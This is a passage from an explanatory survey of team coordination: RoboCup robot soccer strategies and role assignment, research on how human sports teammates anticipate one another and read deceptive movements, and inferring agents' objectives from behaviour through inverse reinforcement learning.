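Soccer players can, however, talk freely before the match and at half-time. Stone and Veloso had their players use that time to settle what they called a locker-room agreement, which covers the team's formations, the roles in each formation, the conditions for switching formations, and set-plays for corner kicks and other recurring situations. Some of these rules need no messages during play. Their team, CMUnited-97, started with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it was losing by at least as many goals as there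 were minutes left, it switched to a formation with four forwards. If it was winning by at least that many, it switched to one with eight defenders. Every player could track the score and the clock, so they all switched at the same moment.

Stone and Veloso also tested formation changes that one player had to announce. Every message included the sender's current formation and when it took effect. Players adopted any newer formation they heard about and corrected senders who were using an older one. In one test, the goalkeeper announced each change once from the far end of the field. Fewer than half of its teammates heard about it from the goalkeeper, but later messages told the rest, and the whole team had changed after 3.4 seconds on average.

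Stone and Veloso tested this flexibility by playing a team with set-plays and adjustable positions against an otherwise identical team with fixed positions and no set-plays. The flexible team won 34 of 38 games, lost one and outscored its opponent by 223 goals to 82. This shows that a flexible agreement beats a rigid one, but because both teams had agreed on their roles in advance, the experiment didn't test whether agreement works better than inference.

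An agreement can also commit a team to a bad decision. In the semi-final of the 1997 RoboCup simulation tournament, CMUnited-97 met AT-Humboldt, whose players had found a way to kick the ball harder than anyone else. Stone and Veloso rewrote their team's agreement before the match so that it would start defensively. But under the agreement, the team still switched to four forwards when it was losing near the end, and it lost 6–0. Stone and Veloso thought the score might have been closer without the switch.

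*STP* (Browning, Bruce and colleagues, 2005) organises a team's decisions into skills, tactics and plays. A skill is a single robot's action, such as kicking. A tactic combines skills into a job for one robot, such as shooting at the goal, and a play gives every robot on the team a sequence of tactics. The robots follow a play to create chances, but can also take unexpected ones. Teams in the Small Size League, where this design originated, have a central controller. *Distributed, Play-Based Role Assignment for Robot Teams in Dynamic Environments* (McMillen and Veloso, 2006) distributes plays and role assignment across four-legged robots that make their own decisions. *Skills, Tactics and Plays for Distributed multi-robot control in Adversarial environments* (de Koning, Mendoza and colleagues, 2017) adapts the STP design for another league in which each robot also controls itself.

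### How B-Human divides up the field

B-Human, a team from Bremen, won several humanoid robot soccer competitions in 2026. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture the team used, which its designers compare to systems more than 20 years old. The robots learned to walk, kick and stand up by reinforcement learning, but people wrote the rules for playing as a team.

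Before a match, the team selects either the strategy for up to five players or the one for up to eleven. Each strategy contains several tactics and the conditions for switching between them. B-Human uses "tactic" to mean a formation of the whole team, which differs from how Browning and colleagues use the word. The tactic called 112, for example, has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards in front of the goalkeeper. Each position in a tactic has a label, such as left midfielder, and a location on the field. The positions are also ranked by importance, so the robots know which to leave empty when a penalty takes a player off the field.

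The robots choose a tactic by majority vote. Each one checks how long the ball has been ahead of or behind a certain line, and how many field players are available, then includes its vote in its messages to the others. Every robot counts the votes for itself. In a tie, the lower-numbered player's choice wins. If the ball stops close to the line, three of five robots might estimate that it is just beyond the line while two estimate that it is just short. All five would then adopt the majority's choice instead of splitting between two formations. For kick-offs and penalty kicks, the robots don't need to vote because they choose a set-play from facts they all know, such as the score.

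Once each robot has a tactic, it works out which position every player on the team should take. It assigns the goalkeeper role by player number and the other positions based on how far each robot would have to walk. It measures these distances from each player's last reported location, including its own, even though it has a more recent estimate of where it is.

Deliberately using old data keeps the robots in agreement. Suppose only one position is open. Robot 1 last reported that it was 3.0 m away and has since moved to 2.6 m, while robot 2 has reported its current distance of 2.8 m. If robot 1 used its current distance, it would take the position itself. Robot 2 still has the old report, so it would go there too. If both use the reported distances, they agree on robot 2, which has to walk only 20 cm further than robot 1 would have.

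### The assignment rule

Now suppose two robots have to fill positions A and B, and these are the distances:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0 m | 3 m |
| Robot 2 | 3 m | 5 m |

Robot 1 is standing at A. If it stays there, robot 2 has to walk 5 m to B. If robot 1 goes to B and robot 2 to A, each walks 3 m, for a total of 6 m. Minimising the total distance would give the first option. B-Human's rule gives the second, because the formation is complete only when the last robot arrives, and at equal speeds that happens after 3 m of walking instead of 5 m.

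The full rule is to make the longest walk as short as possible, then the second-longest, and so on. The simplest way to apply it is to list every possible assignment and compare them. B-Human's robots make decisions 60 times a second, so they have less than 17 milliseconds for all the computation in each cycle. With six field players there are 720 assignments, which the robots could check in time. With ten there are 3,628,800, and checking them took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

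The Hungarian method is a much faster way to assign robots to positions, but it minimises a total. MacAlpine, Price and Stone (2015), in *SCRAM*, showed how to make it minimise the longest walk by changing the numbers it adds up. The program replaces each distance with the cost

2^r,

where r is how many distances in the table are strictly shorter. No distance is shorter than 0 m, so it costs 2⁰ = 1. One distance is shorter than 3 m, so both 3 m walks cost 2¹ = 2. Three distances are shorter than 5 m, so it costs 2³ = 8. Keeping robot 1 at A now costs 1 + 8 = 9, while moving both robots costs 2 + 2 = 4. The cheapest total is therefore the assignment with the shortest longest walk.

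This works for tables of any size because each cost is greater than the sum of all the smaller costs in the table. Here, 8 is greater than 1 + 2 + 2. Reducing the shorter walks therefore can't make up for a longer one.

The Hungarian method finds the cheapest total without listing the assignments. Subtracting the same number from every cost in a row lowers the total of every complete assignment by that amount, so it doesn't change which one is best. The same is true of columns. The costs in the example are

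- robot 1: 1 and 2
- robot 2: 2 and 8

Subtracting each row's smallest cost leaves 0 and 1 for robot 1, and 0 and 6 for robot 2. Subtracting 1 from column B then leaves 0 and 0 for robot 1, and 0 and 5 for robot 2. Robot 2 has a zero only at A, so it goes there, and robot 1 goes to B. With the original distances, the same steps would send robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B. Larger tables may need more rounds of subtraction.

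The costs grow quickly, but each is written in binary with a single 1 and the rest zeros. Eleven robots and eleven positions give 121 distances, so every cost fits into a 128-bit number, which modern processors handle easily. With ten field players, Hasselbring and colleagues found this method roughly 7,000 times faster than checking every assignment. It took about 0.02 milliseconds, close to the 0.022 milliseconds that MacAlpine and colleagues had measured for ten robots.

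The rule also prevents some collisions and keeps robots from repeatedly switching targets in some cases. Suppose two robots stand at 0 m and 2 m on a line, and the positions to fill are at 4 m and 6 m. Each robot can walk 4 m, or the rear one can walk 6 m and the front one 2 m. Both options total 8 m, so a rule based on total distance could select either. If it selects the second, the rear robot walks into the front one, which has stopped in its way. The totals also stay equal as the robots walk, so the robots might keep switching targets. B-Human's rule selects the first option and keeps it. MacAlpine and colleagues prove that the rule always avoids collisions and keeps its assignments, but their proof assumes robots of zero width that walk in straight lines at the same constant speed towards fixed positions.

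In simulations with ten robots placed at random on a 100 × 100 grid, the longest walk averaged 45.8 units with this rule, compared with 55.6 when roles were assigned to minimize total distance. The rule made the average walk only 8% longer. Its effect on match results was small. Against three of the best simulated teams of 2013, including an earlier version of the team using the rule, it improved the average goal difference by 0.02 to 0.11 per game compared with fixed roles. In another simulator, a team that used the rule beat an otherwise identical team with fixed roles by an average of 0.12 goals per game over 10,000 games.

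### Playing the ball and finding space

One player also has to go for the ball, which B-Human calls an active role. Before 2022, a teammate would move in to replace whoever was chasing the ball, which drew the players together. Now the chasing player's position in the formation stays reserved, so the players are more spread out and passes are more useful.

The robots choose the ball player by comparing how soon each could get behind the ball and face the opponent's goal. A robot that has fallen over or recently lost the ball gets extra time added to its estimate. The current ball player gets a bonus, which prevents two robots from repeatedly swapping roles when their times are close.

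A rolling ball moves too fast for the robots to rely on old reports of its position, so each robot uses its own latest estimate and works out how long its teammates would take to reach the ball from their last reported locations. This lets the robots react sooner, but they disagree more often. B-Human tunes the system so that they are more likely to send two players to the ball than none, which is also the less harmful mistake in the loose-ball example.

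Each of the other robots looks for the position with the highest rating for its role within its own Voronoi cell, which is the part of the field closer to its assigned location than to any teammate's. A defender's ratings are higher for places between the ball and its own goal, and between dangerous opponents and the goal. When the ball is in the opponent's half, a midfielder moves towards it to be ready for a counterattack. For every role, ratings are higher near the target the robot last announced, so that its teammates' expectations remain roughly right.

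Because the cells don't overlap, robots that agree on the tactic and the assignment can't choose the same spot, even if they disagree about where the ball and the opponents are. B-Human also computes the cells in advance for every allowed combination of positions, so when a player is missing, its neighbours already have larger cells. *Multi-Agent Coordination for a Partially Observable and Dynamic Robot Soccer Environment* (2024) describes a team that instead draws its Voronoi diagram around the opponents and stations players at the corners of the cells, far from any opponent. This helps players find open space, but robots that see different opponents will draw different diagrams.

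The robot with the ball estimates, for each teammate except the goalkeeper, the probability that a pass will arrive and the probability that the teammate will then score. It multiplies the two and compares the result with its own chance of scoring directly. Suppose that chance is 12%. A pass to one teammate has an 80% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of then leading to a goal, or 16% overall. A pass to a second teammate has a 40% chance of arriving and a 35% chance of then leading to a goal, or 14% overall, so the robot passes to the first. It also gives a bonus to the teammate it had already chosen, so small changes don't make it hesitate. If the receiver is already close to the ball's path, the robot kicks harder to give opponents less time to intercept.

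### Lost messages and unknown opponents

Even with the same rules, robots can disagree if messages arrive late or not at all. The league allows each team 12,000 messages per match. Over 20 minutes, that is about two per second for each robot in a team of five, and fewer than one per second in a team of eleven. A B-Human robot can walk at up to 2 metres per second, so in the larger team it could be more than 2 metres from its last reported position before it sends another message. Wireless problems can delay updates further. For this reason, B-Human's robots also watch one another and combine what they see with what their teammates report.

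In *Positioning to Win*, MacAlpine, Barrera and Stone (2012) tested voting in a simulator where players could send only 20 bytes at a time. Each of nine robots calculated an assignment for the whole team, and the robots then voted on which one to use. Over five minutes of play, they all used the same assignment 100% of the time with voting and 36% without it.

Their matches suggest that changing roles without coordinating can be worse than never changing them. The full team beat a version with fixed roles by an average of 0.19 goals per game and a version without communication by 0.30. Against two outside opponents, the version with fixed roles also did better than the one without communication, by 0.40 and 0.93 goals per game. The robots that couldn't communicate could in principle choose better roles than the fixed ones, but they often disagreed about which robot should take which role.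 They also had no reports from teammates about where the ball was, so the results don't measure the value of voting alone.

More surprisingly, a team whose players all ran to the ball, except the goalkeeper, played about evenly with the full team and beat the two outside opponents by larger margins than the full team did. MacAlpine and colleagues explain that few teams in that league could pass well, so crowding around the ball was a good way to keep it. Collision avoidance also kept the players from tripping over one another. A spread-out formation helps little unless the players can pass to one another, as B-Human's can.

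A team can also avoid disagreements by letting one robot decide for everyone. *Rhoban Football Club* (2024) describes how the robots of the 2023 champions in the Kid-Size humanoid league elect a captain, which collects the others' reports, assigns all the roles and broadcasts the result. This prevents the robots from calculating conflicting assignments, but one that misses the broadcast may keep an outdated role. A B-Human robot that misses a message can still calculate the assignment from the last reports it received.

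None of these agreements include the opponents. B-Human's robots don't share sightings of opponents, so each robot tracks only those it has seen recently itself. The opponents' positions affect which of them a defender marks and which passes look safe. Hasselbring and colleagues don't describe the robots estimating what an opponent is trying to do or what kind of team it belongs to, and the team chooses its tactic based on the ball and the number of available players. The robots therefore treat opponents much as traditional self-driving cars treat other drivers, even though they can predict their teammates in detail.

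### The 2026 season

This was enough to win every match B-Human played in 2026 with three or five players per side. Hasselbring and colleagues list 24 such games at four competitions, with a combined score of 283–12. The closest was a 6–2 win over whIRLwind Amsterdam in Beijing. At RoboCup itself, the team won eight games with a combined score of 73–3, including a 10–1 win over Rhoban.

Hasselbring and colleagues give two reasons for this success. B-Human already had software for team play and passing, developed over several years on smaller robots called NAOs. It also had new walking and kicking skills, which they say "made the existing software effective". The robots were fast enough to challenge for the ball anywhere on the field, and could kick quickly and accurately at different strengths. The team did not test its new skills with simpler teamwork, or its teamwork with weaker skills,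 so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. A team that reaches the ball first and kicks accurately might win by wide margins even with a mediocre formation.

At RoboCup, B-Human and HTWK Robots also played the first match between teams of eleven humanoid robots. B-Human played a second later that year at the World Humanoid Robot Games. Both were demonstration matches, and Hasselbring and colleagues don't give the scores. The matches show that the robots could run the whole system with eleven players on a field of up to 308 square metres, but not how well the system coordinated them. The team plans to develop more sophisticated behaviour for eleven players and to teach its robots to deal with balls in the air.

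## How trained human players coordinate

B-Human's robots divide the field among themselves using a rule that anyone can look up in their software. Human teams also assign positions and rehearse set plays, but every match produces situations that players haven't rehearsed and rarely have time to discuss. Practised teammates still make complementary movements, and sport scientists disagree about how they do it.

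One explanation is that teammates know the same things. A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of a situation, which lets them explain what is happening and predict what comes next. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse applied the idea to expert teams in 1993. If teammates' models match, or at least complement one another, each player can anticipate the others without speaking. *Do we agree on who is playing the ball?* (Raue, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2020) describes these models in tennis doubles as including knowledge of the task, such as where a ball will land, and of the team, such as which partner has the stronger return.

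The rival explanation is that teammates have learned to see the same openings. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word affordance for an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular person. A gap between two defenders may be an affordance for a fast runner but not for a slow one. Silva and colleagues applied the idea to teams in a 2013 paper, *Shared knowledge or shared affordances?* According to *Team Cognition in Sport*, they hold that coordination depends on teammates becoming attuned to the same opportunities. Carrilho, Lopes and Araújo (2026) give a soccer example in *Team Cognizant Action*. An attacker draws a defender out of position, and the ball carrier and another teammate both see the space this opens. The ball carrier passes into the space and the teammate runs into it, without either needing to consult a stored plan.

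A player who coordinates through shared mental models would resemble a robot with agreed roles or a belief about its partner, while one who coordinates through shared affordances would resemble a robot with a trained policy.

### What teammates know about each other

The best evidence for shared knowledge comes from baseball. Gray, Cooke and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Team Coordination in Baseball Using a Novel Joint Decision Making Paradigm*, showed infielders the same hit from different positions on the field, cut off the view and had each player decide how to react. The players couldn't talk, signal or see what the others did. Teammates' decisions still fitted together better than those of players from different teams, and on balls hit near the middle of the field, teammates also decided faster. Teammates did worse when they watched from an unfamiliar position than from their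 own, but still better than players from different teams.

General knowledge of how to play a position can't explain this, because players from different teams had it too. Gray and colleagues suggest that teammates knew one another's habits and how much ground each could cover. Nobody could see a partner move, so players had to recall that information from memory. The two partners need not have remembered the same things, though. If one infielder knows that his neighbour is slow to the left, and the neighbour knows only his own limits, they can still divide the balls well.

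Raue and colleagues tried to measure the overlap directly by showing 29 men's doubles teams 35 video clips. Each clip stopped 80 milliseconds before an opponent hit the ball. Each player said whether he would take the next ball if he were at the net, and whether his partner would. The partners' answers agreed on 60% of the clips. Players said they would take the ball about half the time, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

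On the six easiest clips, partners agreed 70% of the time. In a pilot study with 20 other players, about 90% gave the majority answer on those clips, so two pilot players picked at random would have agreed about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the real partners, because they had only three seconds to answer and because Raue and colleagues chose the easy clips based on agreement among the pilot players. Even so, the results don't suggest that partners agreed more than strangers would. The teams had played together for almost five years on average, but years together did not predict agreement. Agreement was also unrelated to the players' answers on a questionnaire about shared knowledge, a common measure in earlier research. With 29 teams, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

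Other studies are more favourable. An earlier study of tennis doubles found that partners who expected the same responses from each other also adjusted their positions to each other better during matches. *Understanding a Player's Decision-Making Process in Team Sports*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of collective knowledge and reports that shared tactical knowledge was consistently associated with better decisions. Some of these studies followed teams through coaching, which may also have taught the players what to look for. But in interviews for *Shared Situational Awareness in a Professional Soccer Team*, players described some situations in the same way and contradicted one another about others.

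### What players see on the field

Experiments and match data show that players respond to the openings in front of them. In one virtual-reality study, a rugby player with the ball faced three defenders, and where a gap opened influenced whether the player ran or passed, and to whom. In real soccer matches, passes depended on where teammates stood, how open the passing lane was and how closely opponents were marking them. *An Integrative Perspective on Interpersonal Coordination in Interactive Team Sports* (Steiner, Macquet and Seiler, 2017) cites both findings as support for the affordance account. They are also consistent with the mental-models account, since even a player with a plan has to look for a free teammate.

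Carrilho and colleagues therefore point to how whole teams move. They describe an earlier analysis of a soccer defence that tracked the angle between each defender, the ball and the goal. For most of the play shown, these angles changed together as the defenders adjusted to the ball and compensated for one another. At times the pattern broke because some defenders failed to adjust. Carrilho and colleagues argue that such patterns need no central controller or stored model of the team. They also object that theories of mental models don't explain how players could store, update and share such a model during a match.

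The pattern doesn't prove that players perceive one another's opportunities, because B-Human's robots calculate one another's roles and would probably produce something similar. Carrilho and colleagues acknowledge that little research directly links shared affordances to coordinated action in teams. Their best support for the claim that players perceive these opportunities comes from outside matches. For example, people who watch someone walk can judge quite accurately how high that person can jump.

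The affordance account also has trouble explaining how a player chooses among several good options. If three teammates are open, the ball carrier sees three affordances and needs some other way to pick one. Mental models have trouble with new situations, because a plan has to exist before the situation arises, and two players who stand in different places and have different skills are unlikely to understand a new situation in the same way.

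Steiner and colleagues try to combine the two, and illustrate this with an invented basketball play. The guard has the ball, and one forward blocks the defender marking another forward, who runs behind the three-point line. The guard sees him open and passes, and he shoots. Nobody planned the pass, but the team has agreed that after every shot two players go for the rebound while the guard and the shooter run back to defend.

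They add a third process, in which players with no plan and no obvious opening combine what they see with what they remember. Before the forward got free, the guard had weighed how closely opponents were marking each teammate against how well that teammate shoots from a distance. This is plausible, but a theory that allows for plans, perception and any mixture of them fits almost any result. It can be tested only if it specifies which of them matters more in which situation.

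### Reading an opponent's body

Players also have to anticipate people who share no plans with them. Researchers usually study this with occlusion tests, which stop a video just before or during an action and ask what happens next. Raue and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which experts predicted actions earlier and more accurately than novices. Experts can do this even when an opponent is reduced to a few points of light. *Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves* describes such tests and reports that body movement is the most important cue. *Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that training with cut-off videos improved anticipation on video and on the field.

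Opponents can exploit this skill by giving misleading cues. Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), in *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, distinguish deceit from disguise. Deceit supplies false information, as when a rugby player leans left before running right. Disguise hides or delays the true information, as when a tennis player prepares every stroke the same way.

*How to Trick Your Opponent* reviews 24 studies with 1,166 participants. Of the 21 that compared deceptive with honest movements, 17 found that deception made participants worse at anticipating an opponent's action. Experts generally coped better than novices, although in French boxing the more skilled boxers reacted to more fakes. Raffan and colleagues describe the first study of the rugby side-step and a replication. In the first study, skilled players predicted a runner's direction equally well with and without a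 fake. In the replication, fakes fooled skilled players, but less often than they fooled novices.

The difference lies partly in what players watch. In the replication, skilled players looked more at the runner's hips and legs, and novices at the chest. Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, put players in a virtual rugby match and found that experts' judgements followed the runner's centre of mass, while novices' followed the turn of the upper body and the placement of the outside foot. A runner can turn the shoulders one way and go the other, but can't change direction without moving the centre of mass.

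When tennis players disguised a stroke until late in the movement, skilled opponents had fewer cues to read and lost some of their advantage. In most of this research, observers watch a single opponent and never influence what that opponent does, whereas a defender in a match can also feint or force the attacker to commit early.

A robot that updates its belief with the noisily rational model could fall for the same fakes, because it would count a step meant to mislead as evidence for the wrong direction.

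### Predictable to teammates but not to opponents

If coordination depends on anticipating teammates, better teams should consist of more predictable players. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this outside sport in *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance*. Teams of three flew a simulated spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each looked out through a different window. Every team did three sessions of 45 trials, with up to 15 rings per trial.

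A neural network then predicted each member's controller movements in the half-second before a ring. Its input was the preceding second of the spacecraft's path, along with the other two members' controller movements, brain activity, pupil size and other signals. Predictability was the correlation between predicted and actual controller movements, averaged over the three members. This analysis covers only 10 of the 18 teams. Teams with more predictable members passed more rings (β = 3.20, P < 0.001). Teams with more synchronized brain activity or pupil changes did no better, and those with more synchronized controller movements did slightly worse, if anything. That makes sense in a task where each member has a different job.

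The network made its predictions partly from brain recordings that no teammate could see, so the result doesn't show that the members predicted one another. The network also received the spacecraft's path as input. If the craft is drifting left of the next ring, a competent pilot will steer right, so skilled teams may be predictable simply because their members respond correctly to the situation. That would fit the affordance account at least as well as shared mental models. Teams also passed more rings in later sessions while their predictability stayed about the same, so predictability can't explain how they improved.

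In a match, players have to be predictable to teammates without being predictable to opponents. Ichikawa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Applying team strategies for dynamic coordination*, used tracking data from three-on-three basketball to study how hard attackers are to anticipate. They measured this as entropy, which for a choice among options with probabilities p_i is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

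If an attacker uses four moves equally often, the choice of move has an entropy of 2 bits. If the attacker uses one move 85% of the time and the other three 5% each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. If the four moves are equally common but teammates know from a hand signal which one is coming, the opponents still face 2 bits of uncertainty while the teammates face none.

Ichikawa and colleagues compared players selected to represent their prefecture in Japan with university players from a regional third division. They focused on the attacker who had to decide when to help two teammates and when to stay out of their way. Before the university team received some coaching on this role, the university attacker's movements had about the same entropy as the elite attacker's. After the coaching, the university attacker's movements had lower entropy than the elite attacker's. The elite attacker's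 movements had lower entropy than simulated random movement.

The similarity before coaching makes entropy hard to interpret. An expert who chooses among several rehearsed moves and a less skilled player with no settled pattern can be equally hard to anticipate. Ichikawa and colleagues expected this result and take the expert's entropy to reflect a wider range of strategies, but indecision could produce similar entropy. They calculated entropy from court positions, not from defenders' guesses, and each team had only three attackers.

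### From movements to aims

Models of match data often predict what players will do without identifying what they want. Ichikawa and colleagues describe earlier models that estimate the probability of a shot, predict players' paths or simulate what would have happened if a player had passed at another moment. They note that this research has left out the thinking behind players' behaviour.

A statistical method for passing decisions comes closer. For each pass, the researcher lists every teammate who could have received the ball, and records how open each one was, how skilled the ball carrier considers them and whether the team's plan favoured them. The player who received the ball is coded 1 and the others 0. A logistic regression then estimates how much each factor mattered:

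log(p / (1 − p)) = b_0 + b_1 × openness + b_2 × skill + b_3 × plan,

where p is the probability that a teammate receives the pass. If b_2 is 1, each extra point of skill multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7. Steiner (2018), in *Passing Decisions in Football*, demonstrated the approach on decisions in prepared scenarios, to separate what players saw from what they knew about their teammates.

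These weights resemble the ones that inverse reinforcement learning recovers, but they describe what a player's choice depends on rather than the player's objective. Suppose one midfielder wants to keep possession and another wants to score. A pass to an open striker has a 95% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of leading to a goal. A pass back to a defender is just as likely to arrive but then has only a 2% chance of leading to a goal. Both midfielders may well choose the striker. If opponents then mark the striker closely, cutting the pass's chance of arriving to 50%, the midfielder who wants possession passes back. The one who wants to score still passes forward, because 50% of 10% is more than 95% of 2%. A model fitted only to matches with open strikers could predict both players well without showing that they want different things.

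Anticipation experiments have a similar limit, because a defender who follows the runner's centre of mass can predict the direction of a side-step without working out why the runner leaned the other way. Raffan and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that separated predicting an opponent's direction from judging their intention. Soccer players watched an opponent and judged whether the movement was a trick in one task, and which way the opponent would go in another. Brain areas involved in working out other people's intentions were more active when they judged whether the movement was a trick.

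### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Steiner and colleagues propose a virtual-reality experiment in which a basketball player decides whether to pass to a teammate. Its 18 conditions would vary how much space the teammate has (three levels), how well the teammate shoots (three levels) and whether the team has a plan for the situation. The researchers expect space to matter more when there is no plan, and skill to matter less when opponents are marking the better shooter closely. If a plan changed the player's decision while the view stayed the same, affordances alone couldn't explain the choice. The experiment would test only one player's decision, so it couldn't show whether two players share anything.

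Hiding the partner would test that more directly. Suppose two players stand equally far from a loose ball, each wearing a headset that doesn't show the other. With the scoring used earlier for robots, two players who follow the same random rule and have no way to decide which of them should go can average at most 1/3. A practised pair that scored well above this would have to be using something they remembered about each other or had agreed on. If the pair did well only when they could see each other move, perception would be the better explanation.

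Headsets could also show the two players different fields. One might see a gap open on the left and the other on the right. Players who rely on the openings they see would then head for different places, while players following a rehearsed plan would still coordinate their movements.

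## Whether behaviour reveals objectives

A defender can follow a runner without knowing what the runner wants. A robot that plans by solving a game needs the other agent's objective, and it usually has only behaviour to infer it from. In the earlier calculation at the gap, the robot knew that the other agent would drive at 1 if it were alone. Suppose it now knows neither that preferred speed, g, nor θ, the weight the agent gives to the two of them arriving fast together. The robot drives at 0.8 and sees the other agent at 0.6. If 0.6 is a best reply, then

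g − 0.4θ = 0.6.

This is one equation with two unknowns. It fits an agent with g = 1 and θ = 1, which is making room for the robot. It also fits an agent with g = 0.6 and θ = 0, which likes to drive slowly and ignores the robot. Intermediate combinations, such as g = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, fit too.

Watching for longer doesn't help if the robot stays at 0.8, because each new reading gives the same equation. But if the robot slows to 0.4, the three candidates would drive at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. If the robot sees 0.8, then g − 0.2θ = 0.8. Subtracting the first equation leaves 0.2θ = 0.2, so only g = 1 and θ = 1 fit both observations.

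This works better the more the robot varies its own speed, and a robot that always drives at the same speed cannot tell whether others are responding to it. If each reading of the other agent's speed has a typical error of 0.05, the typical error in θ is about 0.35 when the robot's two speeds differ by 0.4, and about 1.4 when they differ by 0.1.

### Acting to find out

A robot that considers only its immediate cost may avoid actions that would reveal the other agent's objective. Suppose the robot has narrowed the candidates to the agent that makes room (g = θ = 1) and the slow driver (g = 0.6, θ = 0), and considers them equally likely. If the other agent responds to whatever speed u the robot picks, the robot's cost is u²/2 − u + 1 with the first and u² − 1.4u + 1 with the second. The average of the two is lowest at u = 0.8, where it is 0.52. But both agents respond to that speed by driving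 at 0.6, so the robot would learn nothing about which one it has met and would keep choosing 0.8.

If the robot knew which agent it faced, it would drive at 1 with the first and 0.7 with the second, and its average cost would fall to 0.505. It can find out by driving at 1 once, because the first agent would then slow to 0.5 while the second stayed at 0.6. This raises the robot's cost by an average of 0.03 compared with driving at 0.8. Knowing the answer then lowers its cost by an average of 0.015 in each later encounter with the same agent, so the experiment is worthwhile if there are more than two such encounters. Driving at 0.9 would add only 0.0075, but the two agents' speeds would then differ by 0.05, which sensor noise could easily hide. If the other agent is the one that makes room, the experiment also raises that agent's cost from 0.64 to 0.75.

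A robot can act in ways that make another agent reveal its objectives, which roboticists call active information gathering. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had an autonomous car choose movements that would reveal a human driver's style or attentiveness, and found that it estimated these better than a car that only watched. Theorists have also studied how to choose which situations to observe when inferring a single agent's reward. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this theory to work by Metelli and colleagues in 2021.

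### Objectives that no experiment can separate

Some differences between objectives never show in behaviour. Doubling the other agent's cost for every pair of speeds doesn't change its best reply. Random mistakes don't reveal the difference either, because a noisily rational agent with twice the cost and half the β makes every choice with the same probability as before. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because the agent still ranks its options in the same order.

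That is true for a robot that only needs to predict the agent, but not for one that weighs the agent's cost against its own, as *Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes. Suppose g = θ = 1, and the robot minimises its own cost plus k times the other agent's. With k = 0 it drives at 1, with k = 1/2 it drives at 2/3, and with k = 1 it stops and lets the other agent through. Doubling the scale of the other agent's cost has the same effect as doubling k, and the robot can't learn the right scale from the other agent's behaviour.

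An agent may also care about things it can't control. If the agent at the gap dislikes fast robots, its cost might include an extra term, 3u. The agent controls only its own speed, v, so it drives as it would without that term.

Freihaut and Ramponi study how much ambiguity of this kind remains for an observer of a game. They define the feasible reward set as all the rewards under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium, and illustrate it with two hunters who each choose between a stag and a hare. In the version they calculate, each hunter gets 3 if both choose the stag, 1 if both choose the hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria.

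An observer who sees both hunters choose the stag can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other kept to the stag. The observation doesn't limit what either would get if the other chose the hare. The feasible set therefore includes a game in which the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and another with an equilibrium in which one hunter chooses the stag and the other the hare. An observer who picked either game could predict what the hunters are doing now, but might be badly wrong about what one would do if the other switched to the hare.

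One remedy is to keep only the rewards that fit every equilibrium of the original game, but the observer would then need to know all of those equilibria, and finding even one is computationally intractable in general. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use entropy-regularised games, in which each player gets a bonus for randomising and so behaves like a noisily rational agent. In their example, one hunter has β = 0.5 and chooses the stag 78% of the time, while the other has β = 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. (The paper labels 0.5 and 1 as values of λ, its weight on randomness, but its probabilities match only if they are values of β.)

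Let a be what a hunter gains by choosing the stag over the hare when the other chooses the stag, and d what it gains by choosing the hare over the stag when the other chooses the hare. The logarithm of each hunter's odds of choosing the stag is β times the average gain:

log(0.78/0.22) = 0.5 (0.89a − 0.11d)

log(0.89/0.11) = 0.78a − 0.22d

The solution is a ≈ 3 and d ≈ 1, which is correct and rules out both false games. As with the second observation at the gap, the observer gets two different equations, because the hunters have the same payoffs but face partners who behave differently.

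Even so, the observer learns only differences between payoffs. Adding 10 to both of the payoffs a hunter can get when the other chooses the hare changes neither equation, though each hunter would then much rather the other chose the hare. Freihaut and Ramponi also write that the randomness leaves only one equilibrium, which is true in this example but wouldn't be if the hunters chose more consistently. With β = 10 for both, nearly always choosing the stag and nearly always choosing the hare are both equilibria again.

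Objectives are hard to infer from behaviour because an agent's reward depends on what everyone does, while its policy covers only its own actions. If two agents have five actions each, one agent's reward consists of 25 numbers in every situation, but its behaviour gives only the probabilities of five actions. From these an observer can recover at best what each action is worth on average, given how the other agent usually behaves. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, in a zero-sum game where each reward is the sum of one term for the agent's own action and another for its opponent's. But such a sum cannot include a term like θuv, and without that term neither agent at the gap would have any reason to respond to the other.

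Their upper bound on the data required is discouraging too. It grows with the number of combinations of the agents' actions. If each agent has five possible actions, two agents have 25 combinations and six have 15,625. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the bound. The calculation also assumes the observer can sample any situation at will, which a robot in traffic can't do.

Combining several plausible estimates of an agent's objective is not always safe either. In the gap example, the estimates that fit one observation lie on a straight line, so the average of any two also fits. But Li and colleagues show that in games with feedback equilibria, the best-fitting cost functions can form separate groups, and the average of two from different groups may fit badly.

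### Several equilibria for the same objectives

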